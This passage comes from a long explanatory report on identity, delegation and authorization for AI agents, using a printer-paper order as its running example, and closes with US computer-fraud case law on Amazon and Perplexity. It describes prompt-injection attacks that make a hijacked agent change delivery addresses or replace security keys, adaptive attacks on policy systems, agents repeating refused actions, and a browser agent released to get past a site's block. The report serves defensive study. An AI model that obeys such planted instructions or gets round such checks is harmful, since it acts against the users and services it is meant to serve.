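Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which mostly explains how to apply existing standards to agents, has made more progress. WIMSE, a neighboring group that works on identity for running software, considered it in July. Several participants supported it, while one objected that it conflated definitions. By September, Kasselman and colleagues had a new version under WIMSE's name. The OAuth group had separately adopted a draft on carrying identity between organizations, and the IETF (2026) invited final comments on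 that draft by May 11.

| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token exchange and the `act` claim | Published standard, 2020 |
| OAuth group's draft on identity across domains | Carrying a user's identity and permissions between organizations | Adopted; final comments invited to May 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Applying existing standards to agents | Adopted by WIMSE by September 2026 |
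| McGuinness | Consistent use of `act` | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | Signed records of each handover | Individual draft, June 2026; expires December 8 |
| *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* | Combining several OAuth extensions for agents | Individual draft, July 2026 |
| *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* | Statement of the problem between organizations | Individual draft, August 2026 |

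NIST's project on agent identity, which has issued a proposal for comment, is at an earlier stage than the adopted drafts.

### A signed record of what Alice approved

A token that names the agent shows who may place orders, but usually not which order Alice wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, is meant to record that. South describes its main component, the *mandate*, as a cryptographically signed record of the user's instructions. There are two kinds:

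1. Alice tells her agent to buy printer paper for at most $40 and send it to her saved address. An *Intent Mandate* records this instruction.
2. The agent finds the paper for $32. When Alice approves that purchase, her approval signs a *Cart Mandate* for it. If she authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

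The two approaches answer different questions about the same order:

| Record | What it contains | Whose approval it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Token with an `act` claim | agent.example may place orders for Alice until 15:00 | The authorization server's |
| Intent Mandate | Printer paper, at most $40, saved address | Alice's |
| Cart Mandate | One box of paper, $32, saved address | Alice's, or the agent's under her Intent Mandate |

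If the agent bought $400 of paper, anyone with the Intent Mandate could see that the purchase broke Alice's limit. A structured OAuth permission can contain the same limit, but the authorization server keeps or issues that record. With a mandate, a payment company or a court could check her approval without relying on the shop.

South writes that the two mandates create a "non-repudiable audit trail", meaning that Alice couldn't later disown her approval. But a valid signature proves only that her key signed the text. As with an OAuth approval, the agent may have written the wrong limit, Alice may not have read the text, or the agent may have pressed the button itself.

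Approval on a separate device would prevent the last of these. Kasselman and colleagues recommend having the authorization server send a request to the user's phone. They also warn that a confirmation in the agent's own window does not count as authorization unless the authorization server turns it into a grant.

Mandates also don't prevent every mistake an agent can make. If the shop or payment company enforces the Intent Mandate, a planted product description can't redirect the paper to another address, but it could still persuade the agent to buy a poor brand for $39.

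### When the name is missing or says too little

A shop can receive a delegation token and still log only `user=alice`, because software written before the shop accepted agents may read `sub` and skip the `act` claim. According to McGuinness's draft, companies have to rely on their own conventions because there are no consistent rules.

The agent's name can also get lost between systems. South suggests that companies put a gateway in front of older services. The gateway would accept a detailed agent token and exchange it for the plain key the old service expects. Agents could then use the service without changes to it, but the service's log would show only the key. The same can happen when an agent uses a tool over the Model Context Protocol and the tool then contacts GitHub or another platform. The protocol does not fully standardize how the tool should log in to that platform, so the platform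 may not receive the agent's name. To identify the agent, an investigator would have to match the older service's log with the gateway's, or the platform's log with the tool's.

Even a complete log may identify too little. Kasselman and colleagues set out the minimum that a log should record, which for the printer paper might be:

| Required information | Printer-paper order |
|---|---|
| Agent | https://agent.example |
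| User | alice |
| Service or tool | Order service |
| Action and decision | Place order, allowed |
| Time and request number | 14:02:11, no. 58213 |
| Any security or risk assessment behind the decision | Low risk |
| Any withdrawal of access, and its cause | None |

They also require that the log reveal any tampering. But agent.example may be running thousands of copies of the agent at once, including one that Alice started from her phone and another that reorders her supplies every month. Unless the identifier distinguishes them, the log doesn't show which copy bought the paper. Fletcher's presentation to the OAuth group also distinguished an identifier for a class of software from one for a running instance. South adds that the model and its version matter, since an update can change how an agent behaves under the same name.

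The log also has no entry for Alice's instruction. Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives its *mission* and note that people usually express it in ordinary language, but their specification doesn't cover translating it into permissions. In *Agent Auditing Architecture*, an individual draft from May, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an effective audit has to link what the user intended to what the systems did. They also point out that an agent's permissions can change during a task, as it makes decisions, starts sub-agents or asks a person for approval. A single log line would miss those changes.

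None of this applies when the agent works in Alice's logged-in browser, because her cookie has no field for naming an actor. If the shop wants to identify agents reliably, it has to offer an interface that accepts tokens and get agent developers to use it.

A hijacked agent is a different problem, because every name in the log is correct. Suppose a product description persuades Alice's agent to change the delivery address, and her token allows that. The log would contain:

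```
14:02:11  user=alice  actor=https://agent.example  POST /orders
          item=printer-paper  total=$32.00  ship-to=new-address  accepted
```

Alice did authorize agent.example, which did place the order. The signed handover records that Liu and colleagues propose would not help either, because a hijacked agent would sign them too. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. This prevents a web page from getting the model to reveal them, but the model can still send an order request to the surrounding software, which will attach the token.

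The agent's name in the log is still useful after the attack. If 50 customers' orders go to the same new address and all came through agent.example, the shop can suspend that agent without locking the customers out of their accounts. It also knows which company to ask for records of what the agent read. The shop or the agent's software could stop the first such order only by checking what the agent was trying to do.

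### Withdrawing access from a chain

If the buying agent receives its token at 14:00 and Alice withdraws her own agent's access at 14:05, the buying agent may be able to keep ordering until its token expires at 15:00. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one. They say it may be desirable to extend a withdrawal to the new token, but leave this to each implementation.

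The delay could exceed 55 minutes. An exchange normally leaves the old token valid, so the buying agent could ask for a fresh one at 14:59. The authorization server can prevent this by giving every new token the same expiry time as the first, or by recording which tokens came from which approval.

Shorter token lifetimes also limit how long a withdrawn agent keeps its access. One sample token in the standard lasts only a minute, but with tokens that short, a busy agent would have to keep requesting new ones. The order service could instead check the token with the authorization server before accepting each order. This cuts off the buying agent at once if the server has marked the whole chain as withdrawn, but the service can't take orders from agents while the server is down.

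For chains that cross organizations, South recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for one system to notify others of security events such as a withdrawn login. Kasselman and colleagues say a service that receives such a notice must act on it without undue delay. But they make subscribing optional, and a service that hasn't subscribed won't be notified that Alice changed her mind.

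South considers the problem worse for macaroons and similar credentials, because an agent can narrow them and pass them on without contacting the issuer, who may not know how many copies exist. This is too pessimistic for the shop's own macaroons. Every narrowed copy still contains the original identifier, "orders for Alice, no. 7731", so the shop can reject them all by rejecting that number. It is harder to cancel one sub-agent's copy and leave the rest working, or to cancel a credential that many other services accept.

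South suggests a simpler protection, which is to have credentials permit only a set number of operations. This limits the harm if they are withdrawn late. If the buying agent's token is good for one order, it can't be used again after the agent has ordered the paper.

A company that discovers a compromised agent also has to remove the agent's identity, because the agent may otherwise stay registered and obtain new tokens. South describes experimental work to extend SCIM, a standard companies use to create and delete employees' accounts, so that deleting an agent in one place removes it from every connected service.

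### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log that helps Alice dispute an order also contains information about her. If a debt-advice charity's agent hires the buying agent to get her envelopes, the shop can see from the nested claims that she is using a debt adviser, which it doesn't need to know to sell envelopes. South warns that records detailed enough for an audit can also let companies track people across services and profile their behavior.

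Jones and colleagues advise issuers to include only the data a service needs, which may mean replacing the user's name with a pseudonym. This would protect little of Alice's data at the shop, which needs her name and address to deliver the order, but a price-comparison service further up the chain could work without either. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and personal tasks, which would also let a service refuse to mix the two.

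*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, individual draft, June 2026) offers a choice of showing a service the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. With the last option, the shop would see the buying agent but not the charity. If the order turned out to be fraudulent, the shop would have to find out from someone else who had hired the buying agent.

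Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log an identifier or hash of each token instead of the token itself, because the token might contain personal details and a thief could use it. Where privacy matters more, they prefer tokens that contain no readable information. The service then has to ask the authorization server about each token, so whoever runs that server can see when and where the agent uses it. This makes no difference if the shop runs its own authorization server, but an outside login company could learn a lot about Alice's habits.

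Cryptography could reduce the conflict. South mentions that an agent could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove it has permission to do something without revealing its identity. But South says that combining these methods with existing identity standards and legal requirements remains a significant challenge.

A more modest option is to split the records between the two companies. The shop could keep the order, the two names and the request number, while the agent's provider keeps the same number with Alice's instruction and the pages the agent read. Neither company would need the other's records unless Alice disputed the order. This works only if the provider has kept its records and is willing to hand them over, even when they show that its agent made the mistake.

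## Limiting what an authorized agent may do, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built controls that check whether an action and its details belong to the task the user set. Knowing who sent a request is not enough to stop a bad order, because a hijacked agent can change Alice's delivery address while every name in the shop's log is correct.

The natural place for this check is the tool call, where the model's output becomes an action, but many agents have no check there. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent gets but do not, by default, authorize each call. An agent with the shop's ordering tool could order anything. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that permission to use a resource does not show that an operation is part of the current task.

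A general spending limit doesn't show this either. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with a limit of $500 per payment. If its user asks it to pay $100, the limit still lets it pay $499.

### A policy for the printer-paper order

Suppose the shop offers its functions to Alice's agent as tools. A policy for her task could look like this:

```
allow find_past_order  when  item == "printer-paper"
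allow read_product     when  item == "printer-paper"
allow place_order      when  item == "printer-paper"
                       and   total <= 40.00
                       and   ship_to == "saved-address"
block everything else
```

The agent finds the paper for $32 and proposes this call:

```
place_order(item="printer-paper", total=32.00, ship_to="saved-address")
```

All three conditions hold, so the order goes through. Now suppose the product page contains a hidden instruction to use a different address, and the agent obeys:

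```
place_order(item="printer-paper", total=32.00, ship_to="9 Harbor Road")
```

The third condition fails, so the software blocks the call. If the agent first tries to edit the saved address, the software blocks that call too, because no rule allows the editing tool. As with a structured OAuth permission, the agent's reason for proposing a call makes no difference.

The policy has two gaps. Unlike the structured permission for the same order, it sets no limit on the number of orders. It also relies on the agent to supply the total. If the shop's tool ignores that figure and charges the current price, the agent could enter $32 for an order that costs $400.

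### Rules on every tool call

The policy above simplifies the rules in Shi, He and colleagues (2025), *Progent*. Their software sits between the agent and its tools. It applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks a call that matches neither. By default, it sends the agent the reason for a block so the agent can try something else.

Few people would write such a policy for every task. A language model therefore writes it from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. Companies and users can add fixed rules that the model cannot override.

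The first policy may be too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The agent learns that it must summarize other messages and post the summary to Slack only after it opens the email. The model can therefore propose changes to the policy during the task, but by then it may have read planted text.

To catch a dangerous change, Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

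```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Lowering Alice's limit from $40 to $32 meets this condition. Allowing the agent to change her address does not, so that change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

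In these tests, however, Progent automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to the results. They mainly show that the model wrote good rules. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. A human reviewer reduced it to zero, but had been told to act as someone with strong security awareness.

The main tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it. The best models of late 2026 resist attacks better still, so Progent would have fewer to stop, but it could still block the agent's own mistakes and overreach.

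Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind. One planted text telling the model to allow all tools when it next updated the policy. The three attacks raised the success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but the same researchers built the defense and chose the attacks.

Progent doesn't work for agents that operate a screen, because a click is only a position on the screen, with no price or address to check. For browser agents, a tool could instead check the web request that the click produces. Rashidi describes one such tool, ceLLMate, which takes this approach because any change to an account must eventually reach the site as a request. In Alice's browser, a similar tool could inspect the order form before it reaches the shop.

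### Permissions derived from the task

MiniScope, a 2025 system, uses the permissions that services already offer. Zhou and Zhang explain that it selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan and forwards the agent's requests without giving the agent a reusable credential. It selects them by considering which OAuth scopes include others and assigning each scope a cost, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

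There may be no single smallest set of permissions. Alice's agent could find her usual paper in her past orders or in the receipts in her mailbox. Permission to read either would be enough, and neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the weights somebody has assigned to them. MiniScope also depends on the scopes a service offers. If the shop has only a general scope for placing orders, choosing the right scope will not enforce Alice's $40 limit.

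**PAuth**, the system in Sharma and colleagues' paper, works out the exact call that the task requires. Alice signs the text of her request, and her agent sends it to the shop. A language model on the shop's server translates the request into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from it the conditions for the order. For the printer paper, the result might be:

```
let item  = shop.last_ordered("printer paper")
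let price = shop.get_price(item)
assert price <= 40
shop.place_order(item, quantity=1, ship_to="saved-address")
```

The shop accepts orders that match and asks Alice about any that don't. It uses its own price, so the agent can't get around the limit by entering a false total.

Some tasks involve several services. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item in a shop for no more than $80 and pay by bank transfer. The bank doesn't know the price and can't trust the agent to report it. The shop therefore signs each value it returns, together with a record of how it obtained the value. The bank checks the signatures, the budget and the calculation before it sends the money.

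To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. In their original wording, 71 of the tasks ran without a question to the user, while the other 29 left out details or referred to other documents. After the researchers filled in those details, all 100 ran without interruption.

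GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did most of the translation, and three other models did equally well on parts of the set. The researchers wrote the 634 calls themselves, so the test shows that the checks work on such calls but doesn't measure how well PAuth would withstand a determined attacker. The tasks were also easier than ordinary requests because missing details had been filled in. For example, "Update my rent payment" became an instruction that named the scheduled payment and the new amount.

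PAuth requires each service to run a language model, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model. Each service also sees the user's full request, so the shop would learn that Alice is willing to pay $40. If the shop sets prices for individual customers, it would then have a reason to charge her $39.99.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents **CapScope**, a system for coding agents that divide work among sub-agents. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, then predicts which files and commands the task will need. CapScope sets access to those files and commands as the maximum for the task. Each sub-agent gets only the permissions it needs, much as the holder of a macaroon can restrict it before passing it on.

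Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a login system. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has arranged for the tests to print an instruction to replace a security key with one the attacker knows. The sub-agent that reads this instruction can run tests but can't edit code, so it can't replace the key. A single policy for the whole task would have to permit code edits, because the repair requires them.

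Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs with planted instructions in five places, such as a code comment or the output of the tests. They ran each combination three times with the model Qwen3.5-Flash:

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
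| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions had almost no effect because the attacks used ordinary operations, such as writing to a project file. CapScope did better than the task policy because it gave each sub-agent different permissions. The model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the protection came from the restrictions.

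All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the coding agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to permissions that were too broad or to planted text that influenced how the main agent assigned work. For each task, they planted the same instruction in all five places and did not adapt it to CapScope, so a skilled attacker might do better. The five small repairs they tested also provide little evidence about large software projects.

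The same division could help Alice. One sub-agent could read reviews and compare products, and another could place the order without seeing the reviews. But the first still has to tell the second what to buy, and a planted review could influence that choice.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applies this separation to the plan itself. One language model sees Alice's request but not the web pages, and writes the plan as a program. A second model reads the pages and extracts information from them but cannot call tools. For the printer paper, the plan might be:

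```
item  = find_past_order("printer paper")
page  = read_product(item)
price = ask_second_model("What is the price?", page)
if price <= 40:
    place_order(item, ship_to=saved_address)
```

The second model might obey an instruction on the page to change the address, but its answer can only become the value of `price`. It can't add a step to the program or change `saved_address`. The model could still report a false price, so the shop's own limit would also be useful.

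The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from. A rule could forbid the agent from emailing an address it found on a web page. The model writes the plan, but someone else has to set these rules in advance. FIDES, a related system, labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and Shi and colleagues point out that someone has to label the sources first.

The user has to trust the planning model, the labels, the rules and the software that runs the plan. CaMeL's plans use a version of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the language's flexibility makes it hard to guarantee where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

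Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's tests covered web and email agents, not coding agents. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness and requires changes to its internal design, while Progent can be added from outside. The loss of usefulness is clear with a request such as "do what this email asks", because the plan can't include the right steps until a model has read the email, which an outsider may have written.

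### A custodian for the credential

An agent that holds Alice's password can use it for other orders, or leak it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, which are add-ons for agents. The paper proposes giving the credential to a *custodian*, a separate program that uses it only for operations the user has approved. The custodian could run on Alice's computer or on a company's server.

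Under their protocol, the printer-paper order would work like this:

1. The agent sends the custodian a proposal for one order of paper at $32 to Alice's saved address. The proposal also gives an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out, in this case one.
2. The custodian adds a random value that it will accept only once and sends both to Alice's phone.
3. The phone shows her the order. If she approves it, a security chip or similar device signs the approval and produces the key that unlocks her stored password.
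4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the password, places the order and sends only the result to the agent.

In step 3, the device signs

```
β = H(label, r, H(o))
```

where *o* is the proposed operation, *r* is the random value, *label* identifies the purpose of the signature and *H* is a hash function. If the agent changes the address after Alice approves the order, *H(o)* changes and the signature no longer matches. If it sends the approval again, the custodian rejects the old random value.

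Yu and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the protocol satisfies six of their seven security requirements. The seventh, protecting the password while it is in the custodian's memory, needs special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each operation, not counting the time Alice takes to decide.

The proof assumes that Alice's phone displays the complete order accurately and that the custodian does exactly what she approved, but not that she reads the order carefully. She can give standing approval for low-risk actions, such as reading her inbox, but a hijacked agent could use that approval too.

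A custodian also helps with attribution, because it can keep Alice's signed approval for each order. The shop's log will still show only her account if the custodian logs in with her password. Other products keep credentials away from agents without requiring the user to approve each operation. They can prevent credential theft, but a hijacked agent can still make harmful requests through them.

| Family and system | Who sets the limits | Where the check runs | What the user must trust | Main drawback |
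|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on each call: Progent | A model, plus any fixed rules from people | Between the agent and its tools | The checking software, the rules and whoever approves expansions | The rules may be too broad |
| Task permissions: MiniScope | The service defines scopes and software selects them | A program that passes on the agent's requests | The scope definitions and the assigned costs | Depends on the scopes the service offers |
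| Task permissions: PAuth | Each service's model, from the signed request | At the service | The service's model and data, and the user's own care in writing the task | Every service has to take part and see the request |
| Task permissions: CapScope | A model, from the request and file names | In the software that runs the agents | The checking software and the first prediction | Runs took about twice as long |
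| Separate instructions and data: CaMeL | A model writes the plan and people set data rules | In the software that runs the plan | The planning model, the labels and the rules | Hard to use when the steps depend on untrusted text |
| Credential custodian: SUDP | The user, for each operation | At the custodian | The custodian and the user's device | The user has to read each request |

Only PAuth makes the check at the shop. With the others, the shop has to trust that Alice's side enforces any limits at all, so it still needs its own defenses against careless or dishonest agents.

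### Simpler controls and approval prompts

A product can also limit an agent without writing a policy for each task. Four common controls would affect the printer-paper order differently:

- *Confirmation before a purchase* can stop an order to the wrong address if the prompt shows the address and Alice reads it.
- *A logged-out mode* protects all her accounts, because the agent has no session to misuse. It also prevents the agent from reordering paper from her account.
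- *A site limit* could keep the agent out of her mailbox, which would have stopped Brave's demonstration attack on Comet from reading the one-time code in Gmail. It doesn't help against a planted review on a site she has allowed.
- *A spending cap* of $40 stops a $400 order but not a $32 order to a thief's address.

These controls work better together. An agent that can visit only the shop and spend only $40 can still send Alice's paper to a stranger, but she would lose at most $40. A spending cap does not protect private information, so it is a poor substitute for a site limit.

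Coding agents often use lists of forbidden commands, but the evidence suggests that these lists work poorly. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. In a test by Bouras and colleagues, such a list stopped almost no attacks. Allowing only the few commands a task needs is safer, because this also blocks commands that nobody thought to forbid.

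Approval prompts are a common last resort, but there is little direct evidence on how carefully people read them. Users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of prompts, but they may have read them and found most of the requests reasonable. A better test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many people refuse the harmful ones. The perfect result from Progent's human reviewer doesn't show how carefully typical users read prompts, because the reviewer was playing a careful user.

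People who have to confirm every tool call will probably stop reading the requests. Of Sharma and colleagues' 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Users would also have to check intermediate figures they had never asked about. An agent may also repeat a refused request. In 27 of the 34 CapScope runs in which the model attempted the planted action, it did so more than once.

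Reserving approval prompts for unusual or costly actions therefore makes sense. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo, and PAuth prompts the user only when a call doesn't match the task. For Alice, one prompt showing the item, price and address would be more useful than five about whether her agent may use the shop's tools.

### Wrong policies and harmful actions within the task

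A model that writes policies can make them too strict or too loose. If a policy allows too little, the task fails, so somebody will probably notice. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the first prediction had left out permission to edit the necessary code. If a policy allows too much, the task still succeeds, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an attacker uses the extra permission.

Sharma and colleagues argue that errors in PAuth will nearly always be of the first kind, because a wrong rule would have to match an attacker's call by chance. The argument is convincing for a bank account number but less so for a limit. If the model misreads Alice's $40 limit as $400, the rule permits many orders she didn't authorize.

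Rashidi found that all the enforcement systems in 39 papers on coding agents assume an honest policy author and do not address mistakes in the policy itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to Progent and adds that planted text may lead Progent to loosen its rules during a task. The solver can detect such a change, but detection helps only if someone then refuses the change.

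An attacker can also stay within the policy, for instance by steering Alice's agent to a poor brand that costs $39. Shi and colleagues excluded such attacks from their AgentDojo tests because Progent isn't meant to stop them. That is fair for a test of permissions, but it means the 1.0% success rate doesn't include them.

Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. Bouras and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy private data between them. An allowed command may also do more than its name suggests. For example, running a project's tests also runs whatever code is in the project. Bouras and colleagues recommend using a sandbox and data-flow controls alongside CapScope.

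The results so far also come from small tests, mostly under favorable conditions. Yu and colleagues cite evaluations in which stronger attacks tailored to the defense defeated published methods for making agents behave well or detecting bad behavior. A fixed check on tool calls should hold up better, because manipulating the agent doesn't change the rules. But an attacker may be able to manipulate the model that writes the rules or the person who approves exceptions.

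### Authority that changes during a task

The access an agent needs can change during a task as well as between tasks. A coding agent may start by reading an error report and then need to change code in another project. Granting it every permission it might need in advance would leave most of them unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions.

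One improvement is to remove permissions once the agent no longer needs them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, which ties a coding agent's permissions to the current phase of its task. For example, Alice's agent could lose access to her past orders after using them to find the right paper. Checking each call doesn't remove permissions by itself, and *CreepScope* (2026) treats least privilege over an authorization's whole life as a separate property.

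An agent's permissions may also need to shrink when circumstances change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when the market becomes unstable. The system lowers the agent's trading limit and changes its authorization from version 41 to version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it because it was approved under version 41. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

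Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible system, *elastic least privilege*. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees how much of the budget it would use before it acts. If its designers have given it the goal of saving its budget, the agent has a reason to choose a less powerful tool and return permissions early.

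In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. The cost also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. If an agent has already acquired a fraction *φ* of that combination, the multiplier is

```
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

One such combination is untrusted text, private data and the ability to change something outside, which is close to the combination behind the GitHub attack. An agent with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5. An agent with two has a multiplier of 3 and can't obtain the third at all.

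Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research agenda and have not shown that it works. Their ban on combining all three properties would also block ordinary tasks. If Alice's agent reads reviews and looks at her past orders, it has two of the properties, so it can't place an order in the same session. Giving up its access to her past orders wouldn't help, because the agent may remember what it read. Handing the purchase to a sub-agent wouldn't help either, because sub-agents inherit the restriction. Alice would have to choose the paper herself and start a new task to order it, with an agent that hasn't read the reviews.

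## Who the law says is acting, 2016 to 2026

A technical control can stop Alice's agent from ordering paper, but it doesn't determine whether the agent was entitled to order it. If Alice lets an agent into her account but the shop forbids agents, both have some claim to decide, because the account is hers and the servers belong to the shop. In the United States, the main disputes over this have been under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking.

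The CFAA forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or by going beyond the access one has. Violations can be crimes, and victims can sue. A company that sues must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Act does not define "access", and it has no rule on whose authorization counts when a user and a website disagree.

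The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a license-plate database for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy limited only his reasons for searching it (Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). The Court did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer system or whether that requires a technical barrier, such as a login.

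### Two permissions in the Facebook case

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set the leading precedent on shared logins in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought together a person's contacts from several social networks. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, and Power used that access to send promotional messages through Facebook.

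Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on. The court held that Power then needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data, and Facebook, which stored it.

The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw the borrower out, and the friend's permission to open the box does not give the borrower a right to return.

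Facebook's letter mattered more than its block on Power's IP addresses. Before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' permission was enough, and the court said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Getting around an IP block would not by itself have violated the act either, because a blocked visitor may not know that the site has withdrawn permission.

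### Amazon's warnings to Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity looked much like Facebook's with Power. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, is the fullest account of how it began. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

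In August 2025 Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in customers' accounts, and told Perplexity that agents had to identify themselves. Amazon's complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that a Perplexity executive falsely claimed Comet was not "agentic". Amazon introduced a technical block on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

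Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on October 31 and sued in early November. It relied on the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* reports that Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Power Ventures* was decided on the same reasoning, that a site's refusal overrides the user's consent.

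Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The courts therefore let Comet's users keep shopping on Amazon throughout the appeal.

### The appeal court's reasoning

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges canceled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. Chesney had concentrated on whether Perplexity had authorization. The appeal judges stopped at an earlier question, which was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and the other published analyses describe these steps:

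1. *Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's.* The assistant sends Perplexity screenshots of the page and gets instructions back, but the browser on the user's computer makes the requests to Amazon.
2. *The assistant could not be the one that accessed Amazon.* The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies, and the judges held that the assistant was a tool, however advanced.
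3. *The user accessed Amazon with the tool's help.* Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, mean that Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers.
4. *Any doubt counted against Amazon.* The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Under Amazon's reading, prosecutors might have been able to charge users with helping Perplexity break in.

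The judges decided the California claim the same way. California's law defines access more broadly, but they held that it still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

*Power Ventures* remains good law. The judges observed that the 2016 court had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. Cooley notes that Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. A site's refusal can therefore still override a user's consent, but only once the site shows that the company itself gained access.

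Even a plaintiff who is likely to win does not automatically get an injunction, and the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. It had also raised security concerns, which did not convince the judges. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

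Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. The court refused on September 10, and no judge had called for a vote on the request, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026).

### Which computer sends the request

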